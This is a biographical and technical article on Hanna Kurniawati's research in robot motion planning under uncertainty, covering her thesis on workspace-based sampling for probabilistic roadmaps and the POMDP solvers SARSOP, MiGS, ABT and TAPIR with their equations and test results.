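# Hanna Kurniawati: career and research in robot planning under uncertainty

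## Doctoral research on robot path planning in Singapore, to 2008

Hanna Kurniawati is a professor in the School of Computing at the Australian National University (ANU). She works on how robots should decide what to do when their sensors, movements and knowledge of their surroundings are unreliable. After a doctorate at the National University of Singapore (NUS), she became a research scientist at the Singapore-MIT Alliance for Research and Technology, MIT's research centre in Singapore. She moved to the University of Queensland in 2012 and to ANU in 2019.

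Kurniawati received her first degree, in computer science, from the University of Indonesia in 2001, according to ANU's *Hanna Kurniawati to spearhead Autonomous Systems Research in Australia's space tech*. At NUS, David Hsu supervised her doctoral thesis, *Workspace-Based Sampling for Probabilistic Path Planning* (2007). She also worked with Jean-Claude Latombe of Stanford University, one of the inventors of the planning method her thesis builds on. She spent a semester under Thierry Fraichard at INRIA Rhône-Alpes, part of France's national research institute for computing.

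Kurniawati's doctoral thesis assumes a robot with an exact map, an exact position and error-free movements. She later became known for work on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a mathematical model of acting under uncertainty.

### Path planning with a perfect map

Motion planning means computing how a robot can move from one position to another while satisfying constraints such as avoiding obstacles. The thesis covers the simplest kind, path planning, in which the obstacles are stationary and only the geometry of the route matters. Kurniawati defends this restriction with two examples. Engineers build assembly lines so precisely that a planner can ignore the remaining error, and a designer can use a computer model alone to check whether a mechanic could remove a part from a machine.

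Planners for such problems work in configuration space, the space of all positions a robot can take, which has one dimension for each independent joint or direction of movement. This space has three dimensions for a flat shape that slides and turns on a table, and four to seven for common industrial robots. Each point in it represents a position of the whole robot, and obstacles become forbidden regions. The planner searches for a curve through the remaining free space. Computing the free space exactly takes far too long for most robots. The fastest planner then known that was guaranteed to find a path or correctly report that none exists needed time exponential in the number of dimensions.

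A probabilistic roadmap avoids that computation. The planner draws a configuration at random and checks whether the robot would hit anything there. If not, it keeps the configuration as a "milestone" and tries to join it to nearby milestones by straight, collision-free moves. An ordinary graph search can then look for a path in the resulting network. The basic version, which Kavraki, Švestka, Latombe and Overmars published in 1996, samples configurations uniformly.

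Uniform sampling works poorly at narrow passages, small regions of free space whose removal would change which parts connect. The probability that a random sample lands in such a region equals the region's share of the volume, which shrinks rapidly as dimensions are added. In one of the thesis's test spaces, two large chambers are joined by a passage one third as wide as the space in every dimension. The passage fills 1/9 of the volume in two dimensions but 1/6,561 in eight, where the planner needs an average of 6,561 samples to hit it once.

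*On the Probabilistic Foundations of Probabilistic Roadmap Planning* (2005–2006), by Hsu, Latombe and Kurniawati, explains why probability is useful in planning even with a perfect map. The planner never has the shape of the free space, only the results of its collision checks. Many shapes fit those results, and the sampling distribution expresses a guess about where the next check will help most.

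They attributed the method's success to visibility. Two configurations are visible to each other if the straight line between them stays in free space, and a free space is ε-good if at least a fraction ε of its volume is visible from every configuration in it. This is enough for milestones to cover the space, but not for them to connect correctly. Correct connection relied on a stronger property, expansiveness, which requires that the region visible from any set of configurations contain a sizeable part from which a sizeable share of the rest of the space is visible. In an expansive space, the probability of a wrongly connected roadmap falls exponentially with the number of milestones. They had no proof that expansiveness is the weakest sufficient condition, and it is often impossible to compute how expansive the space is for a given problem.

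Their experiments tested separately how the distribution of the samples and the source of the random numbers affected planning speed. Earlier work had not distinguished the two, and changing the distribution helped far more. For a point robot crossing a corridor of width 0.03, replacing ordinary pseudo-random numbers with more evenly spread sequences made the uniform planner 1.4 or 4 times faster. Keeping the ordinary numbers but concentrating samples near the edges of the free space made it 92 times faster. For a six-joint arm reaching under a car between the supports of a lift, the best speedups were 3.9 times from changing the number source and 40.3 times from changing the distribution.

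### Workspace Importance Sampling

Kurniawati's first method uses information from the workspace, the robot's physical two- or three-dimensional surroundings. A map of the workspace is available and takes little computation to process, and a tight gap between obstacles there often produces a narrow passage in configuration space.

Workspace Importance Sampling (WIS) first cuts the free workspace into triangles, or tetrahedra in three dimensions. It then estimates the local width of the gap by the height *h* of each triangle, measured from the sides that lie against an obstacle. It picks triangle *t* with probability

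p(t) = (1/h(t)) / Σᵢ (1/h(tᵢ)),

so that of two triangles with heights 1 and 4, the flatter one receives 80% of the draws. Next it picks a random point in the triangle and a random configuration that puts one chosen "feature point" of the robot there. For a rigid body this is the centroid. For an arm on a fixed base it is the wrist, and the planner solves for the joint angles that bring the wrist to the point. Collision checks and connections then proceed as in any roadmap.

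In an earlier version, described in *Workspace Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Roadmap Planning* (2004), Kurniawati and Hsu picked the cells uniformly and used the heights to set how many attempts each cell received. They acknowledged that the method ignores the robot's shape, so it still samples gaps too tight for the robot, and that it draws orientations uniformly, which hurts performance when a robot must wiggle. In a test with six chambers where an awkwardly shaped robot had to reorient at each opening, a rival sampler that looks for collision-free points between two points in collision did better.

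The thesis gives a theoretical reason for relying on the workspace. Suppose the feature point's position depends linearly on the configuration, as it does for the centre of rotation of a free-flying body. If the robot can move in a straight line between two configurations, the feature point then moves along a straight, collision-free line in the workspace. Every configuration visible from the robot's current one therefore places the feature point somewhere visible from its current position, and the volume of visible configurations is at most a constant times the volume visible in the workspace. This holds in any number of dimensions. Because it is only an upper bound, cramped surroundings imply poor visibility for the robot, but open surroundings do not guarantee good visibility. The linear condition does not hold for an arm with only rotating joints on a fixed base, so Kurniawati uses a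 rougher argument based on distances to obstacles.

### The Workspace-based Connectivity Oracle

WIS fixes its distribution before the first sample, whereas the second method, the Workspace-based Connectivity Oracle (WCO), keeps revising its own. Kurniawati and Hsu published WCO in 2006 in *Workspace-based Connectivity Oracle*, and the thesis develops it. The method relies on the fact that if a robot can get from one configuration to another, every point on the robot has a free path through the workspace. The converse is false, because the separate paths may not fit together into one movement of the robot, so the planner uses them only as hints. WCO works as follows.

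1. It divides the free workspace into triangles and records which of them touch.
2. It takes several feature points, normally the corners of the robot's convex hull and its centre, and gives each its own sampler.
3. For each feature point, it finds the triangle that the point occupies at every milestone, and labels the triangle with the connected piece of the roadmap to which the milestone belongs.
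4. After each new milestone, it searches outward from that milestone's triangle to the nearest labelled one. If the labels differ, the chain of triangles between them becomes a "channel", a place where two separate pieces of the roadmap might join. It drops channels once their ends belong to the same piece.
5. It samples configurations that put the feature point inside a channel.

A learning rule determines which sampler to use next. A sampler receives a reward of 1 when its milestone changes the number of connected pieces, either by merging some or by opening a new one, and 0 otherwise. Rewards raise the sampler's weight and so its chance of selection. The rule splits a small fixed share of the probability equally among all samplers, including one that spreads its points uniformly over the workspace. The rule comes from adaptive hybrid sampling, a planner that Hsu, Sánchez-Ante and Sun published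 in 2005 and that was the strongest competitor in the tests.

Kurniawati ran each planner 30 times on each of four problems, after choosing for every planner the settings that worked best on that problem. The mean times in seconds were:

| Problem | Basic roadmap | Adaptive hybrid sampling | WIS | WCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat body, 3 dimensions, five narrow openings | 75.9 | 23.0 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
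| Flat body, 3 dimensions, turning round in a dead end | 4.1 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Solid body, 6 dimensions, six narrow openings | 94.6 | 56.7 | 80.3 | 25.9 |
| Six-joint arm moving a large plate through a slot | 69.8 | 56.0 | 200.7 | 31.1 |

The thesis's headline speed-up, up to 28 times over the basic roadmap planner, comes only from the first row. On the arm, the speed-up was a little over twofold. Compared with adaptive hybrid sampling, it ranged from 1.8 to about 8 times. WIS did badly on the arm because the wrist's position gives little information about where the plate is, and because many flat triangles lay near the edge of the workspace, where the robot had plenty of room. It drew 961,613 samples, compared with 35,878 for the basic planner. Adding feature points largely fixed this. WCO took 154.3 seconds on the same problem using the wrist alone, 62.0 using the corners of the plate,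 and 31.1 using both.

The hardest demonstration was a simulated bridge inspection. The robot had 35 degrees of freedom, with 11 links on spherical joints and a base that could slide in two directions. It carried a camera to four places on the bridge, partly through a small opening. WCO solved the problem in under an hour in each of five runs, while the basic planner, adaptive hybrid sampling and WIS all failed to solve it in 24 hours. Five runs on one scene is a small sample, but tuning the basic planner seems unlikely to close so large a gap.

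### What the convergence proofs guarantee

Kurniawati proved that both planners are probabilistically complete: if a path exists, the probability of missing it goes to zero as the roadmap grows. The argument takes a path of length *l* that stays at least a distance *d* from the forbidden region and covers it with balls of radius *d*/2. If every ball contains a milestone, the roadmap contains a path. For WIS with *N* milestones this gives

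P(failure) ≤ (⌈2l/d⌉ − 1) · (1 − K·μ)ᴺ,

where μ is the volume of one ball and *K* measures how heavily WIS samples along the path. With *K* = 1 the expression matches the bound for uniform sampling; in tight parts of the workspace *K* tends to exceed 1 and WIS has the better guarantee. WCO's guarantee survives even if every channel misleads, because the uniform sampler always keeps some probability, but its bound is then worse than the basic planner's. It is certain to be better only under conditions such as channels that contain the true route and consist of smaller-than-average triangles.

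Neither planner can determine that no path exists; it can only reach its milestone limit without finding one. Users also can't calculate in advance how many milestones to allow, because *l* and *d* depend on a path that hasn't been found yet. The bound is also very loose. For a path of length 1 with clearance 0.1, in a configuration space with sides of length 1 and *K* = 1, getting the bound below 1% takes about 960 milestones in two dimensions and more than 90 million in six. The planners in the table solved their six-dimensional problems with at most about 14,000. The proofs establish the exponential rate, but the evidence that the methods are practical comes from the experiments.

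### When the world is uncertain

Kurniawati ended her thesis by discussing robots that share a living room with people, where a planner cannot assume that the world is static and perfectly known. She suggested that the quick mapping between workspace and configuration space could help repair a path after something moves, but left open how to plan when the sensors that detect the change are noisy.

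In the thesis, uncertainty arose only because the free space takes a lot of computation to work out, and more computation could remove it. If noise leaves it unclear which room a robot is in, computation alone cannot settle the question. The robot has to act, observe and revise, so it needs a plan that allows for different observations along the way, which a fixed path does not.

The POMDP describes this situation with seven ingredients:

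- a set of states *S*, the ways the robot and its surroundings might be;
- a set of actions *A*;
- a set of observations *O*;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- observation probabilities Z(s′, a, o), the chance of observing *o* after action *a* has led to *s′*;
- a reward R(s, a), negative for costs;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

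The robot never sees the state directly. It keeps a belief *b*, a probability distribution over the states, and after each action and observation updates it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a).

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, the factor Z gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

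Suppose a stationary robot is in room A or room B and assigns each a probability of 50%. Its sensor identifies the right room 80% of the time, with independent errors, and now reads "A". The weights are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for B. Dividing each by their total, 0.50, gives probabilities of 80% and 20%. A second "A" reading gives weights of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or about 94% and 6%. If the second reading were "B" instead, the probabilities would return to 50% each.

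A policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief, and the best policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards. Suppose a delivery to the right room earns 10 points and one to the wrong room loses 100. At 80/20, delivering to A scores 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points on average; at 94/6 it scores about +3.5. If the penalty for another reading is small, under a good policy the robot takes another reading after the first "A" and delivers after the second. Gathering information is thus an action like any other, chosen for its effect on later decisions.

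Planning over beliefs requires a much larger search. With two rooms, one number describes the belief, but with 1,000 possible states it takes 999. The planner must find good actions across this continuous space while looking many steps ahead. Kurniawati next worked on this problem with Hsu and Wee Sun Lee, and they developed the algorithm SARSOP.

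## Postdoctoral work in Singapore: the SARSOP algorithm and marine robots, 2008 to 2012

Kurniawati stayed at NUS after her doctorate as a research fellow under Hsu and Wee Sun Lee. The three wanted to make POMDP solvers, algorithms that compute a good policy, fast enough for common robot tasks. She then moved to the Singapore-MIT Alliance for Research and Technology (SMART), where she worked on planning for marine robots until she left for Queensland in 2012.

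### Exact and point-based solvers

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that solving POMDPs exactly is computationally intractable. One cause is the size of beliefs, which grows with the number of states, and another is the number of possible futures. One of the tasks below has six actions and 103 observations, so each belief has up to 618 successors, and after two steps there are up to about 382,000. In the years before SARSOP, the best exact algorithms could spend hours on a problem with a dozen states.

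Solvers of this period store a policy as a set of α-vectors. Each vector corresponds to one plan and lists the plan's average reward from each state. The delivery robot in the previous section earns 10 points in the right room and loses 100 in the wrong one, so the vector is (10, −100) for delivering to A and (−100, 10) for delivering to B. Giving up has the vector (0, 0). A plan's value at a belief is the average of its vector's entries, weighted by the belief's probabilities, and the robot follows the plan with the highest value.

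A "backup" adds a new vector by looking one step further ahead. Suppose that another sensor reading costs 1 point, that γ is 0.95, and that the robot gives room A a probability of 80%. If the reading is "A", the best continuation is to deliver to A; if it is "B", the odds are even again and the robot should give up. The plan "read, then decide" therefore has the entries

α(A) = −1 + 0.95 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 6.6

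α(B) = −1 + 0.95 × (0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0) = −20.

At 80/20 this plan is worth about 1.3 points, compared with −12 for delivering immediately. The same vector also helps at beliefs where the solver did no computation. At 90/10 it is worth 3.9 points, compared with −1 for delivering immediately.

Point-based solvers exploit this by sampling a limited number of beliefs, doing backups only there, and relying on the vectors to cover nearby beliefs. In 2003, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun published PBVI, the first such solver to do well on a large problem. It could handle about 1,000 states, roughly ten times as many as the usual test problems had, according to *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving*. By 2008, Smith and Simmons's HSVI2 performed best overall.

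### How SARSOP works

In *SARSOP*, Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee considered which beliefs a solver should sample. They distinguished three nested sets. The first contains every possible belief. The second contains the beliefs that the robot can reach from its initial belief by some sequence of actions, and PBVI and HSVI2 already sampled only from this set. The third, usually much smaller, contains the beliefs that the robot can reach if it always acts optimally. A solver needs only the third set, but identifying it in advance requires the optimal policy.

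In 2007, Hsu, Lee and Nan Rong proved two theorems that show why the smallest set is worth looking for. Even if a modest number of small balls would cover the set, computing a near-optimal value is still NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. But a solver that already has the centres of such balls can compute the value in time that grows roughly with the square of their number. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the right beliefs, since planning over them takes comparatively little computation. SARSOP approximates the set and repeatedly refines the approximation as it runs.

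SARSOP guides the guesses by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief. The α-vectors give the lower bound because they describe plans the robot could follow. The upper bound starts from an optimistic calculation, such as one that assumes the robot can always see its true state. The sampled beliefs form a tree rooted at the initial belief, and SARSOP repeats three operations on this tree.

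**Sampling.** SARSOP samples beliefs by following one path down the tree. At each belief it takes the action with the highest upper bound, then the observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds at the root. HSVI2 chooses in the same way, but the two solvers differ in when they stop. Because of discounting, a target gap of ε at the root allows a gap of ε/γᵗ at depth *t*. With γ at 0.95, a gap of 1 at the root allows a gap of 2.8 at depth 20. If a solver relies on this rule alone, its paths grow longer as the target gap shrinks, and a growing share of its sampled beliefs are ones an optimal robot would never reach.

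SARSOP stops earlier than the rule specifies if results elsewhere in the tree show that the current path cannot matter enough at the root. It goes deeper than the rule specifies if it predicts that the path will raise the root's lower bound. It uses the lower bound because one good action is enough to raise it, whereas the upper bound at a belief falls only when the bounds of all the competing actions have fallen. To make the prediction, SARSOP groups beliefs by their initial upper bound and by how spread out their probabilities are, then takes the average value of the earlier beliefs in the same group.

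**Backup.** SARSOP does backups at selected beliefs in the tree, which carries the new information up towards the root.

SARSOP prunes an action's whole branch at a belief if the upper bound on its expected reward is below another action's lower bound. It also deletes an α-vector if, at every sampled belief, some other vector matches or beats it there and within a small distance. This margin is a safeguard for robots that stray slightly from the expected course. Earlier solvers usually deleted a vector only if it was useless over all possible beliefs, so they kept many more vectors, each of which slowed every later backup.

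The loop ends when the gap at the root is small enough or time runs out, and the solver returns the best policy it has found.

### The tests of 2008

Kurniawati and her co-authors tested SARSOP on six simulated tasks. For each task, they used long runs to estimate the best attainable reward, then measured how long each solver took to reach it, with a limit of two hours.

| Task | States | SARSOP reward | SARSOP time (s) | HSVI2 reward | HSVI2 time (s) |
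|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater navigation | 2,653 | 722.59 | 72 | 721.45 | 720 |
| Grasping | 1,253 | 320.00 | 8 | 319.88 | 60 |
| Integrated exploration | 15,517 | 1.58 million | 5,400 | 1.43 million | 7,200 |
| Rock Sample | 12,545 | 21.27 | 400 | 21.27 | 250 |
| Tag | 870 | −6.13 | 6 | −6.40 | 7,200 |
| Homecare | 5,408 | 16.86 | 960 | 16.88 | 2,880 |

The underwater task shows why a robot needs to plan over beliefs. A vehicle must cross a map from left to right and pass between rocks near the far side, but can find its position only along the top and bottom borders. A planner that assumes perfect knowledge sends it straight across. A good policy first takes it diagonally to a border to find its position, then guides it through the rocks.

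HSVI2 did not match SARSOP's reward within two hours on integrated exploration, where a robot must cross a flooded area without knowing which bridges still stand, or on Tag, where it chases a target that moves away. HSVI2 did better than SARSOP on Rock Sample, where a rover looks for valuable rocks. Its program computes only selected entries of each α-vector, and this shortcut works very well on Rock Sample because the rover always knows its own position. Without the shortcut, HSVI2 reached a reward of only 18.98 after 400 seconds. Kurniawati and colleagues left it out of SARSOP because it loses its effect when movements are uncertain and observations are noisy, which they considered the more common case.

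These results date from 2008 and come from tests on a desktop computer with 2 GB of memory. The tests compared SARSOP with one other algorithm of the time and did not use a physical robot.

### Who invented what

The name SARSOP and the algorithm's central idea are older than the 2008 paper. Hsu, Lee and Rong (2006) had already described an algorithm of that name in an NUS technical report, *Accelerating Point-Based POMDP Algorithms through Successive Approximations of the Optimal Reachable Space*. The report's cover is dated April 2006, but 2007 is more likely because the report is numbered 4/07, Hsu, Lee and Rong later cited it as April 2007, and its reference list includes a paper by Hsu, Latombe and Kurniawati from the seventh issue of a journal's 2006 volume.

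The early version already had the three nested sets, the two bounds and both kinds of pruning. It took its sampling unchanged from HSVI2, so it generated many irrelevant beliefs and deleted them afterwards. Hsu and colleagues wrote that a better sampler would not generate them. They cited probabilistic roadmaps, the subject of Kurniawati's thesis, as a field where specialised sampling had brought great progress. The 2008 version added such a sampler, with the learned predictions and the new stopping rule. Kurniawati was first author of the 2008 paper, which does not list what each of its three authors contributed.

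The 2008 paper does not directly compare the two versions of SARSOP, so it is hard to say how much the new sampler helped. The underwater task has the same numbers of states, actions and observations as a bridge-crossing problem in the report. The early SARSOP took 4,016 seconds on the bridge-crossing problem, while the later version took 72 seconds on the underwater task. But HSVI2's time also fell, from no convergence after 11 hours to 720 seconds, so differences in the stopping criterion or the software probably account for much of the drop.

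In *A Point-Based POMDP Planner for Target Tracking*, Hsu, Lee and Rong (2008) applied the early version to a simulated home robot that had to reach a person soon after a call for help while saving power. In one run, the robot answered all three calls and travelled about 20 units of distance, while the person travelled 141. It let the person out of sight and waited at a spot that guarded both exits from a corner of the house. This behaviour came from the policy computation and was not explicitly programmed.

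The National University of Singapore's *SARSOP* software was first released publicly on 1 July 2008, according to its release notes, and updates continued until 2014. Part of the code comes from an early version of Trey Smith's ZMDP, the program the team used to run HSVI2 in its tests.

### The Test of Time Award

SARSOP first appeared at Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS), a research conference, in Zurich in June 2008. In 2021 RSS gave Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee its Test of Time Award, which goes to high-impact papers at least ten years old. The award recognized their contributions to efficient point-based planning through SARSOP (RSS, *Test of Time Award*, 2021).

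Hsu told NUS Computing (2021) that robotics and AI had been unpopular when the work began almost 15 years earlier, and that "solving POMDP efficiently was considered hopeless". Lee found it gratifying to have helped advance knowledge and technology. Kurniawati said she was "honoured and humbled", and that watching Hsu and Lee lead their group had helped her lead her own.

SARSOP made a recent advance in POMDP planning considerably faster. On the three tasks where it reached the same reward sooner, it did so by factors of 3 to 10. NUS Computing made a larger claim when describing the award: researchers had had frameworks such as the POMDP since the 1960s, but no computational method for applying them to realistic robot tasks. That would mean SARSOP broke a barrier that had stood for about four decades. But PBVI had handled the 870 states of Tag five years earlier, and HSVI2 reached practically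 the same reward as SARSOP on four of the six tasks. The SARSOP paper concludes that POMDPs were "gradually becoming practical for non-trivial robotic tasks", and it credits other groups too. The theoretical barrier remains, as the hardness theorem shows.

### Planning far ahead

The SARSOP paper of June 2008 lists Kurniawati's affiliation as NUS. *Motion Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Long Time Horizons* (Kurniawati, Du and colleagues, 2009) lists it as SMART, with a note that she had done most of the work at NUS. She therefore joined SMART between mid-2008 and 2009. She was a postdoctoral associate there and later a research scientist. She worked in its Center for Environmental Sensing and Modeling with Nicholas Patrikalakis, of MIT's mechanical engineering department, and the roboticist Tirthankar Bandyopadhyay.

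The 2009 paper, with Yanzhu Du, Hsu and Lee, addresses a weakness that SARSOP shares with other point-based solvers. They can handle many states but perform poorly when the robot needs many steps to reach its goal, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The new solver, Milestone Guided Sampling (MiGS), uses a roadmap, an idea from Kurniawati's doctoral field. It samples "milestones" from the robot's possible states, favoring those likely to bring reward or help the robot find its position, and connects them with short sequences of actions. It extends the tree of beliefs by applying a whole sequence at once.

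A robot with eight actions has about 5 × 10²¹ possible sequences of 24 steps. If each milestone has eight outgoing links of six actions each, only 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences remain. The number of possible observation sequences still grows as before. MiGS starts with few milestones and long links, and adds milestones when progress stalls.

In simulation, MiGS brought a robot through a laboratory in 83.3% of trials after 300 seconds of planning. With 1,000 seconds, it succeeded in 88.2% of trials with an aircraft in a tunnel and 96.7% of trials in a search for a moving target. HSVI2 had two hours for each task and succeeded in 0%, 24% and 17% of trials, respectively. Kurniawati and colleagues attributed HSVI2's failures to its reliance on a single heuristic, which misleads the search when the robot must make a detour to find out where it is. They built MiGS on the SARSOP software but did not report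 how SARSOP itself performed on these tasks, which would have been a more informative comparison.

### Boats, currents and uncertain maps

At SMART, Kurniawati and her colleagues were developing robotic boats to survey structures that stand partly in the water. In *Infrastructure for 3D model reconstruction of marine structures*, she, Schulmeister and colleagues wrote that inspecting such structures by hand is slow and dull, and that a minor mistake can endanger both the structure and anyone near it. Currents and wakes created uncertainty for the boats, pushing one more than 50 metres off its intended path in a strait off Singapore. Such errors make it hard to merge separate scans into one model.

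The group used ordinary commercial sensors to scan structures above and below the waterline. Papadopoulos, Kurniawati and colleagues presented the work in 2011 in *3D-Surface Reconstruction for Partially Submerged Marine Structures Using an Autonomous Surface Vehicle*, and followed it in 2013 with a journal article, *Experiments on Surface Reconstruction for Partially Submerged Marine Structures*.

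A planner for such waters has to allow for errors in the boat's movement, sensors and map. *Global Motion Planning under Uncertain Motion, Sensing, and Environment Map*, by Kurniawati, Bandyopadhyay and Patrikalakis (2011), addresses all three. Map uncertainty is the hardest for a POMDP solver, because every uncertain corner of every obstacle becomes part of the state. For example, if two square obstacles have eight corners that can each be in one of four places, and a boat has 100 possible positions and four headings, there are 4⁸ × 400, or about 26 million, states. This was more than either HSVI2 or SARSOP could handle.

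Their planner, Guided Cluster Sampling, is for robots that need to limit how often they make observations. The example was a boat among traditional fishing farms off Singapore, where marine scientists wanted data after several mass deaths of fish. The boat needs sonar to avoid underwater traps, but each sonar pulse disturbs the fish, so a good policy uses few. Between pulses the boat gets no new information about the map, so the planner can divide the large space of beliefs into clusters that assign the same probabilities to the possible maps, and search only a few of them. It looks for places where a pulse would reduce the uncertainty most and for places likely to be the goal, finds paths to them with a low risk of collision, and adds the resulting beliefs to its tree.

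In simulation, with ten minutes of planning, the boat reached its goal in 80%, 74% and 81% of trials on three maps. A reactive method, then common on such boats, sensed continuously and steered around whatever it detected. It succeeded in 45%, 0% and 0% of trials. A planner that allowed only for map errors never succeeded. In a typical run, the boat went to where it expected a parking area, sensed nothing, shifted its belief towards a second possible site, sensed again there and parked. A failure rate of about one in five is high for a boat among fishing traps, and the tests used a simplified sonar. Kurniawati and colleagues also proved that, for problems in which small changes of state or action have small effects, the policy approaches the optimum as the samples become denser. They knew of no earlier such proof for point-based solvers with a continuous range of actions.

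### When the model changes

All these solvers work offline, before the robot acts, so a policy that took hours to compute may be wrong by the time the robot sets out. Around an offshore oil platform, for instance, the current can reverse within a day. In *Point-Based Policy Transformation* (2012), Kurniawati and Patrikalakis proposed repairing the old policy. Kurniawati was by then at the University of Queensland, but funding for the work came through SMART.

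The method first simulates the old policy many times and sorts the beliefs that occur into three groups. Beliefs in the first group assign probability to states where the model has changed. Those in the second do not, but they lead to beliefs that do. The rest are unaffected and keep their old actions. New sampling starts from the second group, because there the robot still has time to steer away from the change. It follows SARSOP's sampling rules and stops as soon as it gets close to an unaffected belief, where the old policy is good enough.

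Kurniawati and Patrikalakis tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle in a cluttered area 250 metres square. In one scenario new vortices appeared on the route, and in the other an existing vortex grew stronger. The repair produced a good policy within minutes. A SARSOP-based solver that recomputed the policy found none of similar quality in two hours, even when it started from the old one.

The method saves time by revising only the affected beliefs, so it can miss a better policy. With high probability, it comes close to the best policy among those that leave the unaffected beliefs alone. But if a change opened a shortcut that the old policy never came near, no recorded belief would be affected and the method would have nothing to revise. Someone also has to know about the change before the robot leaves. Kurniawati and Patrikalakis were already trying to make the repair fast enough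 to run during the mission.

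## University of Queensland: planning while the robot acts, 2012 to 2019

Kurniawati worked in the School of Information Technology and Electrical Engineering at the University of Queensland (UQ) from 2012 to 2019. In her online biography, she describes herself as a faculty member there but gives no rank, and a podcast host introduced her in 2016 as a research scientist. According to the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision's *Hanna Kurniawati*, she became an associate investigator at a national robotics centre in late 2019, when she was already at ANU.

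At UQ she continued the work she had begun with Patrikalakis on updating a robot's policy during a mission. One approach is to include every possible environment in the model beforehand, but when much is unknown, the model becomes too large for any offline solver. The other is to model only what is known, update the model as the robot learns more, and use an online solver, which plans while the robot acts.

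POMCP, which David Silver and Joel Veness published in 2010, was the fastest general online solver of the time. At each step it searched forward from the current belief, chose an action and discarded the results of the search. Changes around a robot are often gradual or local, so much of the discarded work would still have been valid.

### The Adaptive Belief Tree

In *An Online POMDP Solver for Uncertainty Planning in Dynamic Environment* (2013), Kurniawati and Vinay Yadav introduced the Adaptive Belief Tree (ABT), a solver that keeps its earlier planning work. Yadav, of the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, was an intern at UQ.

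ABT builds its policy from simulated histories called episodes. For each episode, it draws a possible state from the robot's belief, picks an action, and runs a simulator to get the next state, an observation and a reward. It repeats the last two steps from the new state until the task ends, further rewards are too heavily discounted to matter, or it reaches a belief where it has not yet tried every action. The simulator replaces explicit transition and observation probabilities, which are often hard to write down for a complex robot.

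Each episode follows a path down a tree whose nodes are beliefs and whose branches are pairs of actions and observations. The states in which episodes reach a node are a sample of that node's belief. ABT estimates the value Q̂(b, a) of taking action *a* at belief *b* by averaging the discounted rewards that episodes collected from that point on.

To choose an action during sampling, ABT uses a rule called UCB1. It takes the action with the highest value of

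Q̂(b, a) + c · √(log N(b) / N(b, a)),

where N(b) is the number of episodes that have reached *b*, N(b, a) is the number that took *a* there, and *c* sets how much ABT explores. Suppose 100 episodes have reached a belief. Ninety took one action and averaged 10 points, while ten took another and averaged 8. With *c* = 5 the scores are about 11.1 and 11.4, so the next episode takes the second action, whose average is lower but less certain.

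The rule applies only once ABT has tried every action at that belief. Until then, ABT picks an untried action at random and estimates the later rewards either by using an ordinary motion planner that ignores uncertainty or by following the existing policy from a similar belief in the tree. It gradually favours whichever method has improved the plan more.

When the model changes, ABT repairs the tree as follows.

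1. It receives the set of affected states, either from a changed map or from a user.
2. It looks these up in a spatial index of all sampled states, which records the episodes that contain each state.
3. In each affected episode, it goes back to the step before the first affected state and simulates the rest again with the same actions. If those actions have become clearly bad, for instance because they hit a new obstacle, a motion planner supplies others. ABT deletes an episode that would need simulating again from the start.
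4. It moves each revised episode to its new path and corrects the averages on both the old path and the new one.

All other episodes stay unchanged. Unlike the 2012 method, ABT keeps sampling after the repair, so it can find a new shortcut far from the old route. With enough time, its policy converges in probability to the optimal one for the current model.

One test put a simulated underwater vehicle on a grid of 51 by 52 cells. It learnt about obstacles at step 10 and about a vortex at step 20. ABT averaged a reward of 185.5 with 43 milliseconds of planning per step, after 364 milliseconds of preparation. POMCP averaged 139.0 with 754 milliseconds per step. ABT was clearly faster, but the 95% confidence intervals for the rewards, ±38 and ±48, overlap. The largest speed difference, a factor of 120, came from a simulated home-care robot, where the rewards were about equal. These results all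 assume that the robot is told which states have changed, and Kurniawati and Yadav did not address how it would get that information.

In her 2021 review of the field, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, Kurniawati explained that reuse helps ABT find good strategies much faster than POMCP when similar beliefs call for similar actions, which she considers common in robotics.

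### TAPIR

Few roboticists would write such a solver themselves. *TAPIR* (2014), by Klimenko, Song and Kurniawati, presented a free C++ implementation of ABT. They saw two obstacles to wider use of POMDPs: most solvers required a fixed model, and most of the software offered only a command-line interface.

A TAPIR user supplies a simulator of a single step, a way to sample starting states, the available actions and a function that marks the states affected by a change. The toolkit connects to ROS, a widely used framework for robot software, and to a 3D simulator. It includes versions of the Tag and Rock Sample problems as templates for finding targets and sampling an environment, and users can change the maps without programming.

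The largest test was a Rock Sample problem with 247,808 states, in which obstacles appeared or disappeared every two to four seconds. With one second of planning per step, TAPIR averaged 20.73 points over 2,000 runs and POMCP 17.49. When nothing changed, TAPIR scored 21.36 and POMCP 18.94. But Silver and Veness had reported 20.01 for POMCP on the unchanged problem, and Klimenko and colleagues could not reproduce that score even after extensive tuning. Part of TAPIR's lead may therefore be due to POMCP performing worse in their tests than in Silver and Veness's. On Tag with changing obstacles, the two solvers scored about the same. Klimenko and colleagues also acknowledged that POMCP would have the advantage if a change made almost the whole policy useless.

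### Continuous actions

ABT has to try every action at a belief before it can compare them properly, which is impossible when the action is a continuous quantity, such as the direction and distance of a push. Random sampling estimates an average well, so it works for continuous states and observations, but it can easily miss the best action.

In *An Online and Approximate Solver for POMDPs with Continuous Action Space* (2015), Seiler, Kurniawati and Singh combined ABT with pattern search. For an action with two dimensions, the search compares a centre point with four outer points, one on each side of it along each axis. If an outer point is best, it becomes the new centre; otherwise, the search halves the distance to the outer points and compares again. The search does not need slopes, which ABT's rough estimates could not provide.

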